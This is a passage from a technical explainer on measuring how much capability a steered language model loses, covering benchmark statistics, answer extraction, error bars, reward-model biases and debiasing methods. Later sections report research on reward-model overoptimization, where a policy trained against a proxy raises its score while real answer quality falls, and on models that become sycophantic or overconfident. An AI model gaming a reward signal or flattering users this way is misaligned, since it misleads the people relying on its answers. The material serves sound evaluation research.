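In the multiple-choice format, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to each candidate answer and took the most probable one as its choice. This is a good way to check whether the model still has the knowledge, but because the model doesn't write anything, a steered model could pass the test and still refuse or ramble when a user asks the same question.

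Guessing also makes scores from different formats hard to compare. A model that knows nothing gets about 25% on a four-option test and about 0% on a test with written answers. To correct for this, subtract the chance score before calculating how much skill remains:

share kept = (steered − chance) / (original − chance)

If a model falls from 70% to 60% on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, it keeps 35/45, or 78%, of its above-chance score. The same fall on a test with written answers leaves 60/70, or 86%. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which skills are most fragile, either correcting for chance or comparing tasks in the same format. Nine of the differences shrank, vanished or reversed. In one study of longer prompts, for example, Mistral-7B lost 34.2 points on GSM8K and 20.3 on MMLU, but those losses were 48% of its above-chance score on GSM8K and 70% on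 MMLU.

### Answers the scorer can't read

Most benchmarks with written answers use a program to extract the final answer from the text. The extraction rule can affect the score more than the model does. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that changing this rule raised one model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

A looser rule for extracting final answers isn't always better. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to the same set of answers. A strict rule that looked for a marker found 1,159 correct answers, and a rule that took the last number found 1,192. A looser search for anything resembling a final answer found only 720, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

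Steering can easily change the format of answers, which strict scoring will then count as a loss of skill. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. One Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 92.9% to 83.3%, while the share of its answers without the required final line rose from 3.3% to 18.2%. Among answers that had this line, accuracy was 96.0% before training and 95.8% after.

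That comparison may make the trained model look better than it is, because the model could have left out the line mostly on questions it found hard. Asking the same questions again in a simpler format is a better check. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this with common-sense questions, a 3.0-point loss that had appeared in all 12 of their fine-tuned models became a 1.7-point gain.

Without such a check, *Third Eye* (2026) could not establish how much of its models' loss on GSM8K came from formatting and how much from weaker problem-solving. After further training, the scorer could extract no number from 10.2% of one model's GSM8K answers, up from 4.5%, and from 15.1% of another's, up from 4.7%. Scores on unrelated MMLU questions barely moved.

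Bad formatting can still be a problem, since software that expects JSON can't use an answer in any other form. Developers should report the strict score, the share of unreadable answers and the score in a simpler format. If the strict score falls but the score in the simpler format doesn't, the model has probably kept the skill.

### Temperature and other settings

A model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, it always takes the most probable next word or word fragment. Developers often test at zero to reduce noise, but this can hide an alignment tax. Suppose steering lowers a model's probability of giving the right answer from 95% to 55% on every true-or-false question. At zero, the model would score 100% both before and after steering. At a temperature of one, where it samples according to its probabilities, its score would fall from about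 95% to about 55%.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results, and advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In an example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeating questions helps most when a model's answers vary a lot between attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions.

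Results aren't fully repeatable even at a temperature of zero. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same Llama model twice with identical settings, and 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. With different hardware or software, up to 2.8% changed. Rounding errors in the calculations caused these changes. By comparing the original model with itself in this way, a developer can estimate how many answers would change even if steering had no effect.

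The two models also need the same prompt layout and scoring rule. Singh tried five changes to the test settings on one unchanged model. Each change switched 0.84 to 1.59 times as many answers between right and wrong as compressing the model did.

### How large the error bars are

Even with identical settings, a benchmark score is uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of the questions a developer could have asked. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, the standard error of its score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model with 70% accuracy on 500 questions, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.05 percentage points.

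If two such models answer separate sets of questions, the variances of their scores add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.05, or 2.90 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±5.7 points. A steered model could therefore score five points below the original by chance.

Comparing the models on the same questions gives a much smaller margin of error, because they will both be right or both be wrong on most questions. Each question scores −1 if only the unsteered model gets it right, +1 if only the steered model does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. If steering has no overall effect, the expected average is zero, so the variance per question is the average squared score. This equals d, the share of questions that only one model gets right. The standard error over n questions is √(d/n).

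If the models disagree on 10% of 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.10/500), or 1.41 points, and the 95% margin is about ±2.8. To find how many questions a margin of m requires, rearrange the formula:

n = 1.96² × d / m²

A margin of ±1 point requires 3.84 × 0.10/0.01², or about 3,800 questions, when both models answer the same ones. With separate questions for each model, the same precision would require about 16,000 each.

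At 10% disagreement, the margin of error is ±4.8 points for HumanEval's 164 problems, ±1.7 for GSM8K's 1,319 and ±0.9 for MATH's 5,000. HumanEval is therefore too small to reveal a tax of two or three points, whatever its difficulty. The disagreement rate varies, so developers have to measure it. Among the compressed models in Singh's data, the median rate was 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading test, many questions concern the same passage, and Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the usual one. Treating all the questions on a passage as one group corrects for this.

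To test for a loss, Kübler and colleagues look only at the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If steering has no overall effect, either model is equally likely to be the one that is right. Suppose there are 50 such questions out of 500, and the steered model gets 33 of them wrong and 17 right, a net loss of 3.2 points. A fair coin would give at least 33 heads in 50 tosses only 1.6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 25,282 questions, Kübler and colleagues could detect a loss as small as 0.79 points.

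### Ruling out an unacceptable loss

A result of "no significant difference" means the data are compatible with no loss, but they may also be compatible with a large one, especially if the developer asked few questions. *Humains-Junior* (2025) compared a small model with GPT-4o on 500 questions and found it 0.8 points worse, which was far from significant (p = 0.72). But the 90% confidence interval ran from 2.5 points better to 4.1 points worse, so the data could rule out a loss of five points but not one of three.

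To show that steering costs little, a developer has to decide beforehand on the largest acceptable loss, M, and then test whether the true loss is smaller. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The steered model passes if

observed loss + 1.645 × standard error < M

The multiplier is 1.645 because the test only has to rule out losses, not gains. If the true loss is exactly M, the model has a 5% chance of passing. With 500 questions and 10% disagreement, the second term is 1.645 × 1.41, or 2.3 points. If the developer accepts a loss of up to three points, the model passes only if its observed loss is less than 0.7 points. If the limit is two points, the model must score slightly higher than the original model to pass.

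A developer can also work out how many questions give a model a good chance of passing. For an 80% chance when steering costs nothing, the number is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / M²

At 10% disagreement, this comes to about 690 questions for a three-point limit, 1,550 for a two-point limit and 6,200 for a one-point limit. If there is a true loss, it is subtracted from M. With a two-point limit, a model that is really one point worse therefore needs 6,200 questions for an 80% chance of passing.

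Singh applied this formula to the disagreement rates of compressed models. For a two-point limit, it gives 2,164 questions for MMLU, 1,184 for GSM8K, 800 for IFEval and 749 for GPQA. These numbers are sufficient for a test that rules out only losses. Singh presents them as sufficient to show equivalence, but that also requires ruling out a gain of more than two points. An 80% chance of ruling out both a loss and a gain of that size takes about 39% more questions.

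The limit should depend on the decision the test will inform. A developer might ask how many wrong answers users would accept in exchange for the new behaviour, or how large a loss would stop the release. Developers rarely do this. Singh examined 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality essentially unchanged, and none had stated a limit in advance.

A developer who can't run enough questions can still report the smallest loss that the data rule out, which is the observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports its results in a similar way, so readers can apply their own limit.

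A loss can also be statistically significant and still acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on puzzles in English and Korean, with the largest acceptable difference in scores set beforehand at ten points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the languages, but by at most 4.8 points.

### Many benchmarks at once

Developers usually run several benchmarks, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. If steering has no effect and a developer tests 20 independent benchmarks at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant loss is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, here requiring p < 0.0025. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after a correction for multiple tests.

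Kübler and colleagues propose three ways of combining benchmarks:

- **Pool all the questions.** This works best when the loss is spread across many skills. But large benchmarks dominate the result. MMLU-Pro supplied nearly half of the researchers' questions, so pooling could hide a loss on a small benchmark such as IFEval.
- **Test the worst benchmark.** A simulation shows how large the worst result would be by chance. This works best when steering damages only one skill.
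- **Combine the p-values.** Fisher's method, a standard formula for this, is a compromise between the other two.

A developer who wants to show that steering causes no unacceptable loss on any benchmark needs the model to pass the non-inferiority test on every one. Requiring more passes doesn't make it easier to pass by luck, so the threshold needs no correction. But harmless steering becomes more likely to fail. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tests, its chance of passing all six is only 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The developer therefore needs more questions in each benchmark.

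### Variation between training runs

Error bars calculated from a benchmark's questions don't account for how much the score would change if the developer repeated the training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a Qwen model three times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some of the starting weights. The original model scored 77.2% on their Greek benchmark, and the three trained models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. A developer who trained only once could have reported a tax as small as 0.8 points or as large as 8.5. The lowest-scoring model also left out the required answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may explain part of its drop in score.

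The standard deviation across the runs was 4.4 points, though three runs give only a rough estimate. If that estimate is right, it would take about 11 runs of each training method to reliably detect a 6.3-point difference between two methods, and about 40 runs of each to detect a 3.2-point difference.

Testing one model on many questions is enough to decide whether to release it. To claim that a training method lowers accuracy, a developer has to train several models with that method and several same-data controls, because asking one model more questions doesn't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

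### Averages that hide opposite changes

Gemma 4's net loss after post-training included some gains, and many individual answers can change even when the average doesn't. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on one MMLU subject, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17.17% from wrong to right. A model like this has no net tax on the benchmark, but it is less useful to someone who relied on the answers it used to get right.

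The number of newly wrong answers doesn't prove forgetting, however. In *Synthesis by Design*, fine-tuning lowered Qwen-2-7B's MATH score by 6.5 points, and the share of problems it newly got wrong was larger. The researchers took this as evidence that the model had forgotten knowledge. But the net loss equals the newly wrong share minus the newly right share, so the newly wrong share exceeds the net loss whenever the model newly solves even one problem.

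Sorting the changed answers by subject and type of error is more informative. *CapTrack* did this for answers with citations and found that fine-tuned models cited sources about as often as before and in the right format, but were less likely to cite the correct source. The developer should also rerun the original model and sort its changed answers in the same way, because any type of error that is just as common in the rerun probably has nothing to do with steering.

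## Scoring answers with a reward model, and the biases in the score

A reward model can score answers to questions that have no answer key. But its score also depends on features that steering often changes, such as the answer's length, its confidence and its agreement with the user.

### From preference judgments to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which turns its internal representation of a prompt and an answer into the score, r. Its training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, where A and B are two answers to the same prompt:

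P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 0.5 gives 62% and 2 gives 88%. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) give the usual training loss for one pair:

loss = −ln σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

The loss is 0.69 if both answers have the same score, 0.13 if the better answer is two points ahead, and 2.13 if it is two points behind. Training reduces the average loss over all pairs, which raises the better answers' scores relative to the worse ones'. Each pair affects the update in proportion to the probability that the reward model assigned to the wrong choice, which is 0.12 when the better answer is two points ahead and 0.88 when it is two points behind.

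A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so training does nothing to prevent such shifts. Scores are therefore comparable only between answers to the same prompt. A poem that scores 4 isn't necessarily better than tax advice that scores 1.

### Comparing two models by their scores

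To measure an alignment tax with a reward model, a developer can follow five steps:

1. Choose prompts that represent the model's intended use, including many that have nothing to do with the new behaviour.
2. Have the original and the steered model answer every prompt with the same settings.
3. Score both answers with a reward model that played no part in the steering, since a model trained to raise a particular score can do so without giving better answers.
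4. For each prompt, subtract the original model's score from the steered model's.
5. Report the average difference with its margin of error, the share of prompts on which the steered model scored higher, and the spread of the differences.

Subtracting scores within each prompt cancels any shift shared by all answers to that prompt. Huang and colleagues used reward models for a similar purpose on a larger scale, ranking 184 language models by their answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval.

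The average score difference can hide lower scores on many prompts. Suppose that steering raises the score by 2.0 on half of 500 prompts and lowers it by 1.4 on the other half. The average difference is +0.3, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.15. This looks like a small improvement, even though the steered model wins on only half the prompts and gives users a lower-scoring answer on the rest.

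The developer also can't get a win rate by putting the average score difference into the Bradley-Terry formula. In this example, σ(0.3) is 57%. Converting each prompt's difference to a win probability first gives 88% on half the prompts and 20% on the rest, an average of 54%. The steered model scores higher on 50% of prompts. These are three different quantities, so anyone reporting a result has to state which one it is.

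An average can also hide how the losses are spread across prompts. If a steered model refuses 5% of prompts, each refusal lowers the score by ten points and nothing else changes, the average falls by 0.5. It would fall by the same amount if every answer scored half a point lower. A histogram of the per-prompt score differences separates these cases, and reading the answers with the largest losses usually shows what went wrong.

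The size of a score difference also depends on the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) scored the same good and bad answers with several reward models. The average gap between good and bad answers was 2.8 points on one model and 10.7 on another. A loss of 0.5 points is therefore more serious on the first, although the formula converts it to the same probability on both. To get a sense of scale, a developer can have the original model answer each prompt twice and see how far apart the two scores usually are.

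### How accurate reward models are

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test for reward models, from 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished requests that people typed into a chatbot. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and passes if it gives the one good answer the highest score, so guessing would pass 25% of the time. These five domains cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic.

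The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. If a reward model strongly favours "red" over "green", then steering that only switches the answer from one to the other will change the score, and the measured alignment tax will include a change in quality that didn't happen.

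The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% accuracy, with 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. Progress since then has been modest; *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports 87.5% for d1-ultra, one of the strongest fast judge models, and 88.5% for Claude Opus when it reasons before choosing.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed a second test, *RM-Bench*, around subtle errors and the influence of style. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings, lists and bold type. The right answer has a more elaborate style than the wrong one in the easy comparisons, the same style in the normal ones, and a less elaborate style in the hard ones.

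One of their examples shows why this is difficult. A correct one-sentence explanation, that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but it only lowered the score to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, so the extra words raised the score more than the error lowered it.

In 2024 the reward model with the highest average on RM-Bench got 89.0% of the easy comparisons right but only 46.6% of the hard ones, which is worse than chance. Newer models do much better on the hard comparisons. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 91.9% on easy comparisons and 70.1% on hard ones. *To Jev or Not to Jev* ran four fast judges on the full test, and they got 73.1% to 82.1% of the hard comparisons right. All four still scored lower on the hard comparisons than on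 the other two levels.

### What benchmark accuracy promises

A reward model with high accuracy can usually tell a good answer from a clearly flawed one. To test whether accuracy also helps in use, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers that one language model had written to the same question. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with how good the chosen answers were on standard tasks. The scores were much less predictive in reinforcement learning, where reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good language models.

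Detecting a small quality loss is harder than either test, because most of the answers from the two models will be about equally good. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that the original model's is better on a share p of prompts, and that the reward model picks the better answer with probability a, making its mistakes at random. The original model will then appear to win on this share of prompts:

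½ + (2a − 1)(p − ½)

If the original model's answer is better on 55% of prompts and the reward model picks the better answer 70% of the time, the original will appear to win on only 52%, so its lead over an even split shrinks from five points to two. Detecting a two-point lead takes about 2,400 prompts, which gives a 95% margin of error of ±2 points. If the reward model made no mistakes, about 380 prompts would be enough, because the margin could be ±5 points.

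Testing on more prompts reduces the error from the reward model's mistakes only if those mistakes are random. If the reward model scores cautious answers too low and steering has made the language model more cautious, the mistakes will systematically lower the steered model's score. More prompts will then make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

### Length, hedging and agreement

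Fein and colleagues looked for such biases in five reward models. One, published in 2023, is built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose makers drew on 40 million preference pairs (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). The fifth comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The Skywork model built on Llama led Malik and colleagues' comparison, and *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that it scores 92.8% on RM-Bench.

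To test for length bias, the researchers took correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K arithmetic problems, averaging about 170 to 180 words. They had a language model expand the correct ones to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model would pick the correct solution equally often at either length.

To test the effect of hedging, they compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on four sets of questions. To test the effect of agreeing with the user, they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions whose answers the reward model otherwise ranked correctly. The table gives the results.

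| Reward model | Picks the correct solution when it is concise | Picks it when it is long | Drop in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Favours the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
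| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The older model rewarded length so strongly that it seemed good at arithmetic when the correct solution was long, although it did no better than chance when the lengths were similar. The four newer models penalised length and often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated to remove the preference for length. Part of the penalty may be deserved, though, since the language model that expanded the solutions could have introduced mistakes or repetition.

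The newer models penalize length only in some cases. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, all four tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. Some of that correlation may reflect quality, since a longer answer can be more complete. A developer can't assume that a reward model has the same length bias on every kind of prompt.

Hedging lowered reward-model accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. A direct answer is better than a hedged one if both are correct, so some penalty for hedging is reasonable, but not one so large that a wrong answer scores higher. On the arithmetic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

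The reward models also scored hedged answers lower when the answer was wrong and the hedge would have helped by warning the user. When two versions gave the same wrong answer, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged one higher only 0.7% to 10.0% of the time, depending on the set of questions.

When the prompt listed several possible answers, the scores also depended on the position of the correct one. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models tended to favour the first. On arithmetic questions with the options in running text, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last.

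The scores also depended on whether an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. If a developer fine-tunes a model on another model's replies, its score may rise or fall partly because it now sounds like that model.

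### Where people disagree with the score

A reward model's preference for a style is a bias only if it departs from what makes an answer better for people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with human judges. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers took the majority view.

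The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The reward models disagreed least often on lists, at about 15%, and more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness. A steered model that becomes more technical or less specific could therefore score higher for answers that people like less.

The researchers traced some of this to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs of answers, when only one answer had a list, annotators preferred it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. Training strengthened this weak pattern. On the rewritten answers, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preference but at −0.12 with people's.

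The reward models, however, favoured the flattering answers about as often as people did, so asking people which answer they prefer won't necessarily reveal this problem.

### Which biases a linear correction removes

Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias without retraining the reward model. For hedging, they took the reward model's activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the activations that corresponds to hedging. If p is this direction, scaled to length one, and h is the activation for a new answer, the correction is

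h′ = h − (p · h)p

This removes the part of the activation that lies along p. Since the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the activations, moving along p no longer affects the score.

The correction cut the average penalty on a hedged correct answer from 22.6 points to almost zero, and the reward models mostly still scored a direct answer higher than a hedged one on questions where they ranked the answers correctly. The correction also reduced length bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy on concise ones. Position bias fell substantially in some reward models but hardly changed in others.

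Correcting for length, position and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. This loss was within the five-point limit the researchers had set.

The same method worked less well on the bias towards agreeing with the user. On one set of questions, it cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured the user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the reward model was wrong and the user was right, it also cut the rate at which the model followed the user, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction for this bias evidently overlaps with the direction for useful information from the user, so removing one removes some of the other. Fein and colleagues put the preference for familiar writing styles in the same class, because it depends on the prompt and is mixed up with the content.

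### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Removing one bias can also make another more important. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. In some runs they penalized every token (a word or part of a word) to discourage long answers.

With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less accurate at predicting which answers were right. Its MMLU scores didn't change, and neither did those of most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models.

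Training with the same reward model but no length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes. It probably had this effect because hedges and qualifications take up words, so penalizing length discourages them. The reward model also already scores confident answers higher. The researchers call this shift from one bias to another "bias substitution".

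They also proved that the usual tests can't rule it out. Reward-model benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, while a language model trained on the corrected score writes new ones. The proof uses four starting models for which the reward model, the correction and every possible benchmark result are the same. After training, one improves without a new bias, one improves but picks up a new bias, one gets worse because of a new bias, and one gets worse because the correction went too far. Even a benchmark that used the true quality of its answers couldn't distinguish these cases.

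Researchers can distinguish them only by examining answers from a model trained or selected with the corrected score. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models and tracking correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published debiasing methods, and none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another.

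A developer who tries twenty versions of a steering vector and keeps the one that a corrected reward model scores highest is selecting for whatever biases remain in the reward model. This selection is much weaker if the developer uses the reward model only to compare two finished models.

### Current ways of removing bias

The simplest way to correct for length bias is to subtract the effect of length from the score. Huang and colleagues estimate how the average score varies with length, then subtract the estimated effect from each answer's score. This raised performance on the first version of RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models.

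The method can overcorrect, in effect replacing a bias towards elaborate answers with a bias against them. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida applied it to the reward model FsfairX in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, but accuracy on the easy ones fell from 88.4% to 59.6%, and the overall score stayed at 71.3%.

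Lamparth and colleagues found a related problem that affects paired comparisons directly. On AlpacaEval prompts, the same method reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled the answers to all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models gave longer answers lower scores after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Scores aren't comparable across prompts, and a correction fitted to pooled scores can adjust for differences between prompts as if length had caused them, so a developer should check the correlation within prompts.

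Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds the neurons most closely linked to five features of style, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and sets each one's activation to its median value. It changes fewer than 2% of the neurons and avoids the large loss on easy comparisons. But accuracy on hard comparisons changed little, going from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other.

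A newer method, *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), learns a correction for each of several features, then chooses which corrections to apply by checking which features most influence the scores on a new set of answers. It needs no preference labels for the new answers and edits only the reward model's last layer. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8%, though the corrected models still got about four in ten wrong.

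Other researchers change the training data or the form of the reward model:

- *Patterning in Practice* raised one reward model's accuracy on hard comparisons from 42.4% to 52.6% by changing its training data, at a cost of 5.6 points on easy ones.
- *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for unknown biases by editing answers and observing how the score changes. It then uses what it finds to build new training pairs.
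- *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the score from readable criteria with a weight for each. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive even though the preferences came from a model instructed to follow a constitution that discourages sycophancy. Because the weight is visible, a developer can change it, and penalizing sycophancy made the tested models less sensitive to the user's stated opinion.

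### How the biases distort a measured tax

These biases matter most when steering changes a feature that the reward model favours or penalizes. Suppose a developer trains a model to admit when it is unsure. The model now hedges on 20% of prompts, and its answers are otherwise identical. If it hedges mainly where it is likely to be wrong, its answers have improved. But if each hedge lowers an answer's score by three points, the average score falls by 0.6, and the developer may conclude that the training has made the model less useful.

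Training a model to be agreeable and confident can produce the opposite error. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made many more mistakes than the originals when a user suggested a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions the reward models could otherwise rank correctly. Some of the warm models' mistakes could therefore have raised their scores, in which case a developer would have recorded a negative tax.

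When steering changes the length of answers, it is less predictable whether the error will raise or lower the score. A model that becomes more concise might score lower with the DeBERTa reward model and higher with one of the newer ones, even if the content of its answers stays the same.

### Checking the score

**A second, unrelated reward model can check the first.** It should have a different base model and different training data. The three Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested share a training method, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Two reward models with opposite biases are more useful. If one favours long answers and the other penalizes them, but both score the steered model's longer answers lower, length is unlikely to be the reason.

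Reward models can still agree because they share a bias. All five of Fein and colleagues' reward models penalized hedged correct answers, so adding more models like them wouldn't have exposed the problem. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found a similar limit when language models act as judges. Five judges ranked nine systems, and their agreement with a ranking based on human votes ranged from 0.167 to 0.889, where 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote of all five reached 0.778, lower than the best single judges.

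Rewriting answers to change only their style measures how many points the style itself is worth. The developer has a language model add hedges to the original model's answers without changing the facts, then compares the scores. But the rewriter may also fix typos or tidy the formatting, and the reward model will score those changes too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) solve this in *RATE* by rewriting twice. The developer has the hedged version rewritten again to remove the hedges, and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both have been through the rewriter, so its other changes tend to cancel out:

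effect of hedging = r(hedged rewrite) − r(plain rewrite of the hedged rewrite)

Suppose the original answers average 3.0, the hedged rewrites 2.6 and the plain rewrites 3.4. Hedging then lowers the score by 0.8 points, the difference between the two sets of rewrites. Comparing the hedged rewrites with the originals would give only 0.4, because the rewriter's other changes raised the score by 0.4. If the steered model hedges as often as the hedged rewrites do and scores 0.7 below the original model, hedging can account for the whole difference.

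The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of incidental changes in both directions, and that these changes affect the score equally whether or not the answer is hedged. A developer should therefore read a sample of the rewrites, especially to check that the facts haven't changed.

**Human ratings of a random sample can check the reward model.** Raters should see the two answers to each prompt in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. With 200 prompts and one majority verdict on each, the 95% margin on the win rate is about ±7 points. That is too wide to detect a small alignment tax but narrow enough to detect a badly biased reward model. If people prefer the steered answer on 60% of these prompts and the reward model scores it higher on only 40%, the developer shouldn't trust the score on the remaining prompts.

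The raters need clear instructions and enough time to check facts, since the hurried contractors Askell and colleagues used could barely tell a small model from a much larger one. They should judge correctness separately from which answer they prefer, so that they don't overlook a mistake because the answer flatters them.

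## When the model was trained to raise the score

A reward model's biases matter more once a developer has trained a language model to score well on it. Training makes any high-scoring answer more likely, including answers that score well only because of the reward model's errors. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. A one-point gain is therefore weaker evidence of better answers if the developer trained the model on that score than if the steering did not use it. A gain on a second reward model is also weaker evidence if that model makes similar errors.

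### A reward model in place of people

To study overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of a model's answers at many points in training, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the answer it scored higher in each pair counted as the better one. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

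They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the best of n answers. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy reward model picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single questions don't closely follow the average trend. The gold reward model also scored the pothole above the sponge, the correct answer, so it is an imperfect substitute for human judgment.

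### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for each method. R is the gain in gold score over the original model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The values of α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain later. The gold score peaks where the slope of R is zero:

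best-of-n: α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β)

reinforcement learning: α − β ln d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

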